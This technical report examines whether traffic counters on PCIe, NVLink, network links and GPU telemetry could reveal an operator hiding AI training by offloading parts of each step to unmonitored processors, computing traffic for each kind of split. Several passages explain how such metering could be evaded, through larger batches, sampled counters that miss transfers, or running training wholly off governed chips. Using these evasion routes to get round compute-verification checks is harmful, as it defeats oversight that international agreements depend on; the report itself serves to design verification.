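# Data traffic on chip and network links as evidence of offloaded AI training

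## Training steps, processors and the links between them

Offloading in AI training means running part of the computation on a processor other than the specialised chip that does the rest. It is an ordinary way to save memory, but it could also be used to hide training. If an inspector monitored the AI chips in a data center, the operator might run part of each training step on unmonitored processors, so that the work left on the monitored chips no longer looked like training. The two sets of processors would then have to exchange data at every step over physical links with published capacities, and metering those links might reveal the offloading. How well metering would work depends first on what data a training step produces and which links could carry it.

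In research on verifying AI agreements, the operator of a computing cluster is called the prover, since it wants to prove that it ran no undeclared work there, and the party that audits this claim is called the verifier (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). Under the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a prover might declare the code, data and intermediate checkpoints behind a model, and the verifier might re-run randomly chosen parts of the job to check the declaration. A governed accelerator is an AI chip whose use the verifier monitors or restricts. An outside processor is a CPU, GPU or other chip that can compute part of a training step and that no one monitors. It may well sit in the same server as a governed accelerator.

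A verifier would want to tell training from inference (the use of a finished model to answer requests) because an agreement may allow one and cap the other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine a rule against training runs above an agreed amount of computation, because the size of a run sometimes serves as a proxy for the risk from the resulting system. They add that later agreements may have to cover inference too. The same chips can do both, so a verifier can't tell which is happening by counting chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that without a reliable check, each party may suspect the others of breaking the rules and race ahead itself.

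Unmonitored processors matter here because any such regime has to define which chips it monitors. Scher and Thiergart expect it to label certain chips as AI chips and exclude the others, as export controls already do. O'Gara and colleagues see this narrow scope as an advantage. High-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would hardly affect anyone else. But the excluded chips include the CPU next to each accelerator.

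### What one training step reads and writes

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Training changes them in small steps. Each step runs a forward pass and a backward pass on a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), followed by an optimizer update.

In the forward pass, the accelerator reads the weights layer by layer, predicts each token from the ones before it and measures the error. It also writes activations, the intermediate results of each layer. A weight in BF16 or FP16, the common 16-bit formats, takes 2 bytes, so the pass reads 2 bytes per parameter.

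The backward pass works through the layers in reverse. It reads the weights again, along with the stored activations, and writes the gradient, which has one number per parameter giving the change that would reduce the error. At 16 bits per number, the gradient adds another 2 bytes per parameter.

The optimizer update uses the gradient to compute new weights. Adam, a popular optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients (the momentum) and their squares (the variance), and uses them to set the size of each change. Rounding to 16 bits would erase small changes, so mixed-precision training also keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight. These three numbers per parameter, at 4 bytes each, make up the optimizer state. For each parameter, the update therefore reads 14 bytes (the 2-byte gradient and the 12-byte state) and writes 14 bytes (the new state and a new 16-bit weight).

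The total that has to fit in memory is smaller than the sum of all those reads and writes, because the update overwrites what it has read. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a paper on the memory that training consumes, worked it out as

$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{weight}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{gradient}} + \underbrace{4 + 4 + 4}_{\text{optimizer state}} = 16 \text{ bytes per parameter.}$$

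GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 3 GB of 16-bit weights but needs at least 24 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter, for its model state in training. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) still uses the 16-byte figure.

The volume of activations grows with the number of tokens in the batch as well as with the size of the model. Rajbhandari and colleagues put it at about 60 GB for GPT-2 with 32 sequences of roughly a thousand tokens each, which is more than twice the model state. Developers usually store only some of the activations and recompute the rest during the backward pass. In this example, that reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but increases computation by about a third.

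The forward and backward passes also take far more computation than the optimizer update. By the formula that Lian and colleagues use, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass takes roughly twice as many. The update takes a small fixed number of operations per parameter, however large the batch. For a batch of a million tokens, the two passes take about six million operations per parameter, and the update takes perhaps a dozen or two. On Lian and colleagues' figures, the GPU in NVIDIA's GH200, a module that pairs one GPU with one CPU, is 330 times as fast as the CPU. A CPU can therefore take over the update without slowing training too much, but it is far too slow for the forward and backward passes of a large model. ZeRO-Offload, a widely cited offloading system, divides the work this way.

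When a single accelerator does the whole step, all these bytes move between the chip and its own memory, and no external wire carries them. If the step is split between two processors, any data that one writes and the other must read has to cross a link.

### Sharding, and why developers offload

When training is split across processors, the reason is usually limited memory rather than concealment. Lian and colleagues note that, at 16 bytes per parameter, an H100 GPU with 96 GB can hold the model state of at most 6 billion parameters. NVIDIA lists 288 GB for its current Rubin GPU, which is enough for 18 billion parameters but leaves no room for activations. A model with a trillion parameters needs 16 TB.

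The simplest way to use many accelerators is data parallelism, in which each one holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the batch and averages its gradient with the others' before the update. This saves time but doesn't reduce the memory each accelerator needs. Sharding reduces it by having each accelerator hold only a slice of the model state and fetch the rest when a layer requires it. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that fully sharding a model of 7.5 billion parameters across 64 accelerators cuts the model state on each from 120 GB to 1.9 GB.

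The accelerators exchange gradients and weights through collective operations, in which every member of a group takes part. In a reduce-scatter, the group sums its gradients, and each accelerator ends with the sum for one slice of the parameters. In an all-gather, each accelerator sends its slice to all the others, so they all end with every slice. An all-reduce gives every accelerator the complete sum, and implementations usually build it from a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather.

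Rajbhandari and colleagues also counted the traffic for a model with $\Psi$ parameters. A reduce-scatter moves $\Psi$ numbers for each accelerator and an all-gather moves $\Psi$ more, so plain data parallelism moves $2\Psi$ per step. Full sharding moves $3\Psi$ because it needs an all-gather of the weights for the forward pass, another for the backward pass, and a reduce-scatter of the gradients. At 2 bytes per number, this is 4 or 6 bytes per parameter per step. Ordinary training on many accelerators therefore loads the links with traffic comparable to the size of the model, even without an outside processor.

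A developer who cannot get enough accelerators can also keep part of the model state in CPU memory, and often lets the CPU do the update. In NVIDIA's current design, one CPU carries up to 1.5 TB of memory, while the two GPUs attached to it have 576 GB between them. Lian and colleagues' offloading system trained a 25-billion-parameter model on one GH200, seven times the size that the GPU could manage alone. Offloading by itself is no sign of wrongdoing, since PyTorch and DeepSpeed, two of the standard software packages for training, both support it. Lian and colleagues describe the typical users as people who adapt an existing model, by fine-tuning it or extending the length of text it can handle, with far fewer GPUs than its original developer had.

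### The links and their capacities

An accelerator in a modern server can send data out in several ways. PCI Express (PCIe) is the standard connection between a CPU and devices such as network cards and accelerators. PCI-SIG, the organisation behind the standard, rates version 6.0 at up to 256 GB/s over 16 lanes, counting both directions. HotHardware's *PCI Express 6.0 Spec Finalized With A Huge Leap In Bandwidth* gives 128 GB/s each way. Version 7.0, which PCI-SIG released in June 2025, doubles the specified rate, but hardware usually arrives some years after a new version.

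NVLink is NVIDIA's own connection between accelerators, and it links the GPUs in a server of 8 or a rack of 72. A related link, NVLink-C2C ("chip to chip"), joins a CPU to the GPUs beside it on the same board. NVLink-C2C has made offloading more practical because it removes a bottleneck that older systems had to work around. The current generation runs at 1.8 TB/s, seven times as fast as PCIe 6.0, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The network card connects the server to other servers over Ethernet or InfiniBand. Makers of network cards give speeds in bits per second and in one direction, so each 800 Gb/s card in Supermicro's *datasheet SuperCluster B300 Front IO* carries 100 GB/s each way. The server described there has eight of these cards for its eight Blackwell GPUs.

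The last column of the table compares the links by the time each would take to send 15 GB in one direction at full speed. A model with 7.5 billion parameters has a 16-bit gradient of this size. Real transfers take somewhat longer.

| Link | What it joins | Bandwidth, both directions | Time for 15 GB one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes | CPU and accelerator, servers of the A100 generation | 64 GB/s | 0.47 s |
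| PCIe 6.0, 16 lanes | CPU and accelerator or network card | 256 GB/s | 0.12 s |
| NVLink, Blackwell | GPU to GPU | 1,800 GB/s | 0.017 s |
| NVLink, Rubin | GPU to GPU | 3,000 GB/s | 0.010 s |
| NVLink-C2C, Vera Rubin | one CPU and two GPUs | 1,800 GB/s | 0.017 s |
| Network card, Blackwell server | server to server, per GPU | 200 GB/s | 0.15 s |
| Network, Vera Rubin | server to server, per GPU | 450 GB/s | 0.07 s |

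Other pages give a higher NVLink figure for Rubin. An NVIDIA table comparing NVLink generations lists a preliminary 3,600 GB/s. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, the company lowered that figure on its product page in early September 2026 without announcing it, and raised the networking figure by 12.5% in most configurations.

The gap between the links affects training speed. In 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues split the individual layers of a 40-billion-parameter model among GPUs in two servers. This arrangement requires heavy communication at every layer, and the GPUs ran at less than 5% of their peak speed. Links have become much faster since then, but so have GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues still call high-bandwidth communication between accelerators a key requirement for training the most advanced systems.

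### Traffic inside the data center and traffic with the world

Network engineers distinguish north-south traffic, which passes between a data center and the outside world, from east-west traffic, which stays among the machines inside. East-west traffic is much larger. Cankaya and colleagues take 100 Gb/s, or 12.5 GB/s each way, as a typical bandwidth for a link at the edge of a data center. That is a small fraction of what a single current GPU can send to its neighbours, though a large site has many such links.

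An edge link has ample capacity for inference. A chatbot's answer leaves the building as text, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the usual format adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token. One edge link could carry some 60 million such tokens a second. The 15 GB gradient from the table would occupy the same link for 1.2 seconds, and a training run would produce a new gradient at every step. Based on this difference, Scher and Thiergart propose letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves while restricting their connection to everything else so that it can carry tokens but not gradients.

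The location of the outside processor determines where a verifier would have to measure. If it is the CPU in the accelerator's own server, the data crosses PCIe or NVLink-C2C as host-device traffic and never reaches a network cable. If it is in another server in the same building, the data goes through network cards and switches as east-west traffic. Only a processor at another site would put gradients on the north-south links. Cankaya and colleagues want to place network taps on those links, but they acknowledge that the taps would guard against the export of results from hidden work without directly preventing the work.

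## How much data must cross when a step is split between processors

A meter on any of these links is useful only if offloading reliably produces traffic for it to count. The argument that it does rests on five premises:

1. If two processors share a training step, data has to cross between them.
2. The amount of data is large and predictable.
3. The data crosses a link that someone meters.
4. Permitted work doesn't produce the same traffic.
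5. The operator can't shrink the traffic out of sight at a tolerable cost.

If all five hold, a verifier who sees no such traffic can conclude that no one is splitting training steps between governed accelerators and outside processors. Seeing such traffic is good evidence that someone is. If permitted work looked the same on the link, the absence of this traffic would still rule out split steps, but its presence would be weak evidence of them.

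The structure of a training step determines whether data must cross between processors, and how much, so both can be worked out before anyone chooses a meter. Both depend heavily on where the operator splits the step.

### Moving the optimizer update outside

The most practical split is the one in ZeRO-Offload, which runs only the optimizer update on a CPU. *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) argues that no other way of offloading an entire component of the model state moves less data.

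They treat the training step as a graph. The nodes are the five values that training stores for each parameter (the 16-bit weight, the 16-bit gradient, the 32-bit weight, the momentum and the variance) and the computations that read and write them. Arrows show which node feeds which, and each arrow's weight is the number of bytes that flow along it in one step. For a model with $N$ parameters, an arrow has a weight of $2N$ if it carries one 16-bit number per parameter and $4N$ if it carries one 32-bit number per parameter. Offloading assigns some nodes to the CPU and the rest to the GPU, and the traffic between the two is the total weight of the arrows that run from one to the other.

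The forward and backward passes are too much work for a CPU, so Ren and colleagues assign both to the GPU and merge them into one node. What remains is a set of loops. In the main one, weights go into the two passes, a gradient comes out, the update turns the gradient into new weights, and the new weights go into the next step's passes. Every node lies on some loop. A split that puts part of a loop on each side has to cut it at least twice, once where data leaves and once where it returns, and no arrow weighs less than $2N$. The minimum is therefore

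$$2N + 2N = 4N \text{ bytes per step,}$$

or 4 bytes per parameter. ZeRO-Offload achieves this minimum by sending the 16-bit gradient to the CPU and copying 16-bit weights back. It also leaves the GPU with only 2 of the 16 bytes of model state per parameter, which is why a single V100, a GPU from 2017, could train a model with 13 billion parameters.

Other placements move more data between the processors. If the 16-bit weights stay in CPU memory, they must cross once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, which makes 6 bytes per parameter with the outgoing gradient. Putting the 32-bit numbers on a different processor from the update that uses them also moves at least 6 bytes per parameter. The worst of the obvious choices is to use the CPU only for storage and do the update on the accelerator, because the whole optimizer state must then cross in both directions. The table gives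 the bytes per parameter for four placements.

| What the outside processor holds and does | What crosses in each step | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer state and update | 16-bit gradient out, 16-bit weights back | 4 |
| The same, but it returns 32-bit weights | 16-bit gradient out, 32-bit weights back | 6 |
| Optimizer state, update and 16-bit weights | Gradient out, weights in for each of the two passes | 6 |
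| Optimizer state as storage, no update | 12 bytes in and 12 bytes out | 24 |

Ren and colleagues point out that in ZeRO-Offload, adding GPUs doesn't change the total traffic between GPUs and CPUs. The GPUs first average their gradients among themselves with a reduce-scatter, and each one sends only its own slice of the average to the CPU. If they skipped this averaging and each sent a complete gradient, the outgoing traffic would grow with the number of GPUs.

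To reach the minimum of 4 bytes per parameter, Ren and colleagues assume mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer, although any optimizer that takes in a 16-bit gradient and returns a 16-bit weight would give the same figure. They also assume that the operator offloads each component of the model state whole, and note that offloading only part of a component moves less data. For example, if the CPU updates a quarter of the parameters, an average of 1 byte per parameter crosses, but the accelerator has to update the other three-quarters, so more of the visible work is training work. The count also assumes 16 bits per number and one exchange per step. Gradient compression, low-rank methods and less frequent exchanges relax those assumptions, but each has drawbacks.

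Delaying the data by a step doesn't reduce the traffic, because the same 4 bytes per parameter still cross in every step. Ren and colleagues tested a version in which the CPU computes one update while the GPU is already working on the next batch, so new weights arrive a step late. They found no loss of accuracy as long as the delay began after the first few dozen steps.

### Moving the gradient computation outside

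An operator could instead run only the forward pass on the accelerator and the backward pass elsewhere. This would concern a verifier more than an offloaded update would, because a model also runs only a forward pass when it reads a prompt. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, so those must be sent to the other processor.

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. If the batch has $B$ tokens, the model has $L$ layers of width $d$, and the forward pass keeps $k$ such vectors per token in each layer at 2 bytes per number, the volume is

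$$2kBLd \text{ bytes per step.}$$

Traffic is proportional to the amount of text in the batch and also increases with the model's depth and width. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters.

A measured case gives a rough value for $k$. GPT-2 has 48 layers of width 1,600, so one vector per token per layer comes to about 5 GB for a batch of 32 sequences of a thousand tokens. Rajbhandari and colleagues give 60 GB for that batch, which implies roughly 12 vectors per token in each layer.

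In principle, the accelerator could send a single vector per layer, and the outside processor could recompute the others from it. Over the whole backward pass, this recomputation would amount to roughly a second forward pass, so the outside processor would do almost all the computation of a training step and the accelerator would save it very little. For the accelerator to be of real help, the operator has to send more of the activations, up to the full dozen vectors. The updated weights also have to return to the accelerator before the next forward pass, which adds $2N$ bytes.

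A model can also be divided by layers, with some layers on the accelerators and the rest outside. Developers call this pipeline parallelism and use it to fit large models on many GPUs. For each token, one vector crosses the boundary in the forward pass, and one vector of the same size, containing error information, crosses back in the backward pass. The traffic is $4Bd$ bytes per step for each boundary, however many layers lie on either side. That can be much less than sending the activations of every layer, and even less than the traffic of an offloaded update. However, the accelerators still run both passes for the layers they keep, so their activity still looks like training.

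### When nothing is shared

The loop argument also shows when traffic would not reveal offloaded training. A split forces data other than the training text to cross between processors only if it cuts the loop from weights to gradient to new weights. An outside processor that holds all the weights and the optimizer state contains the whole loop, so it can carry out the complete training step from the text alone. Text is tiny compared with gradients. A token is usually stored as a number of 4 bytes or fewer, so a batch of 4 million tokens is at most 16 MB.

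In this case, little data crosses the links because the processors share little work. The accelerators contribute nothing to the training, so a meter on their links correctly shows no sign of it. Link traffic can therefore be evidence that governed accelerators and outside processors share the training work, but it can't show that a site does no training. A verifier worried about a second, undeclared cluster would need another way to find it.

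This arrangement would be too slow for a large model if the outside processors were ordinary CPUs. The GPU in a GH200 is 330 times as fast as its CPU, so a run that takes a month on the GPUs would take almost three decades on the same number of CPUs. Moving only the backward pass to the CPUs would help little, because it accounts for two-thirds of the computation. Moving gradient computation outside makes sense only if the outside processors include other GPUs or chips of similar power. If they are CPUs, a verifier should mostly expect an offloaded optimizer update.

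### A worked example

The figures in this example are calculations for an invented training run, not measurements. The model has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers of width 8,192, and each step uses a batch of 4 million tokens. The operator has 512 accelerators, each of which sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition.)

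At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token for the two passes, one step takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP.}$$

The accelerators together deliver about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second and finish a step in 8.2 seconds. The next table shows how much data would cross in that time under each kind of split. The last column divides the total evenly among the 512 accelerators and adds both directions.

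| Work done outside | What crosses | Total per step | Average per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole step | Tokens | 0.016 GB | 0.004 MB/s |
| Some of the layers, with one boundary | One vector per token out, one back | 131 GB | 31 MB/s |
| The optimizer update | Gradient out, weights back | 280 GB | 67 MB/s |
| The backward pass, with recomputation | One vector per token per layer out, weights back | 5,400 GB | 1,300 MB/s |
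| The backward pass, without recomputation | About 12 vectors per token per layer out, weights back | 63,000 GB | 15,000 MB/s |

The offloaded update sends 140 GB of gradients out and brings 140 GB of weights back. Together, these come to 547 MB per accelerator per step, or about 67 MB/s. A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link, common on recent servers, carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. The traffic would use about 0.05% of that capacity each way, or about 4 milliseconds of transfer at full speed in each 8.2-second step.

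Each accelerator would exchange 5.8 TB a day with outside processors, which anyone counting bytes would easily notice. But that is a negligible share of the link's capacity, so a tool that reported only how busy the link was, rounded to a whole percentage, would show zero.

The traffic would stand out more if it all went to a single machine. The outside processors in this example need to store 14 bytes per parameter (the optimizer state and the gradient), or 980 GB, and one of NVIDIA's current CPUs can support that much memory. The machine would receive about 17 GB/s and send the same amount. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 12.5 GB/s, so an operator who put this machine at another site would need more than one such link.

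Sending one activation vector per token per layer takes 5.2 TB per step, about 19 times the traffic of the offloaded update, and the returning weights add another 0.14 TB. This comparison holds for the large batches of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A smaller batch reduces the activation traffic but not the size of the gradient. For this model, activation traffic at the same rate per token would fall below the offloaded update's 280 GB if the batch had fewer than about 210,000 tokens.

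All the rates in the table assume one step every 8.2 seconds. Slow outside processors would lengthen the step, lowering every rate and the speed of training in the same proportion. It is therefore better for a verifier to measure traffic per unit of computation than per second.

### Traffic per unit of computation

For an offloaded update, this ratio is simple. A step with $B$ tokens moves $4N$ bytes and takes $6NB$ FLOP, so

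$$\frac{4N}{6NB} = \frac{2}{3B} \text{ bytes per FLOP.}$$

The number of bytes moved per FLOP does not depend on the size of the model or the number of accelerators. A model with ten times as many parameters moves ten times as many bytes in each step, but the step also takes ten times as much computation. An accelerator working on a model of 7 billion parameters would therefore show the same average traffic as one working on a model of 700 billion, if both ran equally fast and used the same batch size. With a batch of 4 million tokens, one byte crosses for every 6 million FLOP.

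This means a verifier can estimate how much traffic a hidden model's training would cause without knowing the model's size. The verifier needs only the accelerator's speed and a reasonable range for the batch size. If the verifier can also tell where one step ends and the next begins, dividing the bytes sent out in a step by two gives the number of parameters. However, the traffic estimate depends heavily on the batch size, which the operator chooses.

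Small batches make the ratio much larger. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, often uses far less text per step than pretraining. With a batch of 100,000 tokens, each accelerator in the example would exchange 2.7 GB/s with the outside processors, 40 times as much as before.

The cancellation also assumes a dense model, in which every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, which reduces the computation per token. The update normally covers all the parameters, however, so the gradient and the weights that cross are still as large as the whole model. If each token used a tenth of the parameters, the traffic per FLOP would be ten times $2/(3B)$. The formula therefore underestimates traffic per FLOP for the many current models with this design.

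For activations, the batch size cancels out instead of the model size. Dividing $2kBLd$ by $6NB$ leaves $kLd/(3N)$, which depends only on the shape of the model and on how many vectors the forward pass keeps. An operator who moves the backward pass outside therefore can't lower this ratio by using a larger batch. The ratio falls somewhat in wider models, because the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width.

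### How large a batch can grow

An operator could reduce the traffic from an offloaded update by using larger batches. A batch ten times as large cuts traffic per FLOP to a tenth. Developers also have ordinary reasons to use large batches. In *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, Li, Bu and Xu (2026) list better hardware use and less communication among the benefits, but add that beyond some point a larger batch produces a worse model for the same amount of data or computation.

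Researchers call that point the critical batch size, an idea McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2018. The gradient from one batch only estimates the gradient over all the training data. While the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch improves it enough that training needs about half as many steps and the same total amount of text. Once the estimate is good, adding more text to each batch improves it little, and the extra computation is wasted.

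McCandlish and colleagues proposed to predict the critical size from the noise itself, by dividing the variation among the gradients of individual examples by the squared length of the average gradient:

$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\|G\|^2}.$$

Here $G$ is the gradient over all the data and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the gradients from single examples. OpenAI's report on GPT-3 mentions this measure. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the open models OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B and found that it underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. The paper attributes the error to the measure's assumptions, including a simpler optimizer than Adam, which developers use in practice. A verifier who relied on this measure would underestimate how large an efficient run's batches can be,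 and would therefore greatly overestimate the traffic it has to produce.

Newer estimates come from training many models and recording how much text each needs at different batch sizes. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch as the one at which training takes 20% more steps than it would if doubling the batch always halved the steps. When they trained larger models on the same amount of text, it hardly changed. When they trained the same model on more text, it grew. For a model with 302 million parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, they fitted

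$$B^* = 22.91 \times D^{0.47} \text{ tokens.}$$

In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found almost the same exponent using a different dataset, a different way of varying the learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each weight change) and other different settings. Because the two groups' methods differed so much, their agreement is stronger evidence than either fit alone. It also means that model size, which already cancels from the traffic per FLOP, hardly affects the largest efficient batch. That batch grows slowly with the amount of training text, so ten times as much text allows a batch about three times as large.

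A common rule, which Bergsma and colleagues also use, is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best result from a given amount of computation. The 70-billion-parameter model would therefore need about 1.4 trillion tokens of text. For that amount, Zhang and colleagues' fit gives a critical batch of about 12 million tokens. The largest runs behind the fit used roughly 25 billion tokens, so this estimate extrapolates by a factor of more than fifty.

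The cost of going further follows from an equation that Bergsma and colleagues derive from the work of 2018:

$$D = D_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right).$$

$D_{\min}$ is the least text that can bring the model to a given level of error, and $D$ is the text needed with batches of $B$ tokens. $B_{\text{crit}}$ is the batch size at which training needs twice the minimum text, which is a looser definition than Zhang and colleagues' 20% overhead. In this equation, a 20% overhead occurs at a fifth of $B_{\text{crit}}$, so their 12 million tokens correspond to a $B_{\text{crit}}$ of about 60 million. The following table applies the equation to the example, with a $D_{\min}$ of 1.4 trillion tokens. A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes.

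| Tokens per batch | Extra text and computation | Days on 512 accelerators | Traffic per accelerator | Traffic over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 7% | 35 | 67 MB/s | 105 PB |
| 12 million | 20% | 40 | 22 MB/s | 39 PB |
| 60 million | 100% | 66 | 4.4 MB/s | 13 PB |
| 600 million | 1,000% | 365 | 0.44 MB/s | 7 PB |

An operator could cut the data rate to a third with modest extra computation. Cutting it to a fifteenth would take almost twice the computation, and cutting it to less than a hundredth would stretch a five-week run to a year. Total traffic falls even more slowly than the rate, because training needs a minimum number of steps however good each gradient is. In this example the minimum is about 23,000 steps, which would still move 6.5 PB.

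These estimates of the extra text needed are rough, and some evidence suggests that they are too high. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, studied the schedule that many developers now use, in which the learning rate rises, stays constant for most of the run and then falls. During the constant phase, larger batches needed more text to reach a moderate level of error, as the equation implies, but less text to reach a low level, so the equation failed there. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the best batch size rises as training goes on. However, they tested batches of at most 7.5 million tokens, so their results don't show that batches of 60 million would need little extra text.

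Merrill and colleagues also found that batches could be larger. They took saved copies of the OLMo models from different points in training, continued each for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not raise the error. For both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model, it leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. At that size, the accelerators in the example would each exchange about 16 MB/s. The exact batch size depends on how small an increase in error is ignored, and Merrill and colleagues say that they set this tolerance arbitrarily.

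A smaller experiment gives a similar result. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The error was nearly identical up to 1 million and only slightly higher at 2 million. For that amount of text, Zhang and colleagues' fit gives a critical size of about 1.2 million. The optimizer may also matter. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, notes that Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, has been shown to allow larger batches.

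Most developers have no reason to use a batch as large as the critical one, though, because a smaller batch gives the best model for a fixed amount of text. Schaipp compares several published formulas for this best batch size. At 1.4 trillion tokens, his own gives 5 million tokens per batch, and the others range from about 3 million (if each sequence has 2,048 tokens) to almost 20 million. For the accelerators in the example, the traffic would be 95 MB/s at the smallest of these batch sizes and 14 MB/s at the largest. Schaipp also estimates that the largest batch that wastes no more than 5% of the computation is about four times the smallest. An operator could therefore roughly double the best batch size, and halve the traffic, while wasting little computation.

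Batch sizes used in practice are consistent with this. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trained models on 1 billion to 152 billion tokens. It took the critical batch size from Zhang and colleagues' fit, reduced it by 20% for safety and rounded down to a power of two, which gave about 2 million tokens for the largest runs. Zhou and colleagues used a constant batch of 4 million tokens in their main comparison and got better models when they raised the batch from 2 million to 6 million in stages.

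If the batch size rises during a run, the traffic per FLOP falls. In Zhou and colleagues' schedule, it would fall to a third of its starting value. Li and colleagues calculate that the best batch-size schedule depends on the total budget and the learning-rate schedule. The best batch size is constant for some learning-rate schedules and rises or falls for others. Li and colleagues report that following the best schedule improves computing efficiency by 6% to 15%.

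Traffic is hardest to reduce at the beginning of a run. Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size is close to zero when training starts and then climbs quickly. When they trained OLMo 1B with a batch size that grew to match, they needed 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly lower error. With an offloaded update, 43% fewer steps would mean 43% less total traffic. None of that saving would come from the early steps, whose small batches send far more data across the link for the same amount of computation.

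## What link meters count, and who controls them

In the worked example, an offloaded optimizer update moves 5.8 TB a day for each accelerator. A verifier can detect this traffic only if a meter counts it on the link that carries it. Data centers already contain many meters, because operators use them to find slow links and faulty cables. Accelerators, CPUs, network cards and switches have counters, and a verifier could add taps to the cables. Meters far from the accelerator are easier for a verifier to control, but less of the offloaded traffic passes them.

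### Counters on the accelerator

NVIDIA's GPUs measure their own PCIe traffic, and software on the server can read the measurement through NVML, NVIDIA's GPU management library. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, each call tracks a byte counter for traffic in one direction over 20 milliseconds and returns the average rate.

A monitor that makes this call once a second observes the link only 2% of the time. In the example, each accelerator sends out 273 MB of gradients per 8.2-second step. At the full speed of a PCIe 5.0 link, that takes about 4 milliseconds, so each transfer has roughly a 2.4% chance of overlapping one of the 20-millisecond windows. Most minutes of monitoring would show nothing. Over an hour, the monitor should catch about ten of the 440 transfers, and a reading that covered a whole transfer would show 14 GB/s. The average of many readings would approach the true rate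 of 33 MB/s if the calls fall at random points in the step. If both the calls and the steps repeat at regular intervals, the calls may keep landing at the same few points and miss every transfer. A verifier can avoid this by making the calls at random times.

A running total doesn't have this problem. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists the readings available from DCGM, its software for monitoring GPUs across a data center, and they include cumulative counts of the bytes a GPU has sent and received over PCIe. The difference between two readings includes every byte that crossed between them, but doesn't show when each one crossed. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* gives 10 seconds as the default interval at which one cluster-management tool collects GPU readings. That is too slow to separate steps of 8.2 seconds, but a running total read even once a day would show the 5.8 TB.

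A verifier would have to specify exactly which number it wants. NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry* describes two of DCGM's PCIe readings as rates in bytes per second, so logging them at intervals doesn't give a total. AMD's GPUs provide both accumulated and instantaneous figures, according to AMD's *XGMI and PCIe metrics sampling and monitoring*. NVIDIA also warns that a GPU or driver may not support some of the readings in the catalogue, and the NVML call doesn't work in virtual machines that use NVIDIA's GPU-sharing software.

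DCGM also covers the other links on the accelerator. It counts NVLink bytes, but it gives running totals only from the fifth generation of NVLink, which NVIDIA introduced with Blackwell. It reports traffic at the ports of each NVSwitch, the chip that connects the GPUs in a server or rack. For NVLink-C2C, it gives the bytes in each direction with and without packet headers. The PCIe counts include headers, which inflate them slightly.

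The catalogue also has running totals of the clock cycles in which a GPU's tensor cores, its units for matrix multiplication, were active. A verifier could divide the bytes on a link by these cycles to estimate traffic per unit of computation. The estimate would be rough, because operations per cycle vary with the chip and the number format.

None of these counters records what the data was, and the PCIe count doesn't show where it went. In many servers the network card and the disks also exchange data with the GPU over PCIe, so the count combines their traffic with the CPU's. The network card keeps its own count, which the verifier could subtract to isolate most of the traffic between the CPU and the GPU.

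NVIDIA's CPUs provide a second measurement of NVLink-C2C traffic. *NVIDIA Tegra SoC Uncore Performance Monitoring Unit (PMU)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists counters for the CPU's end of the link, and software can select a particular GPU's port. A verifier could compare the CPU's count with the GPU's, since the two should match, but software on the same server reports both.

### Counters on network cards and switches

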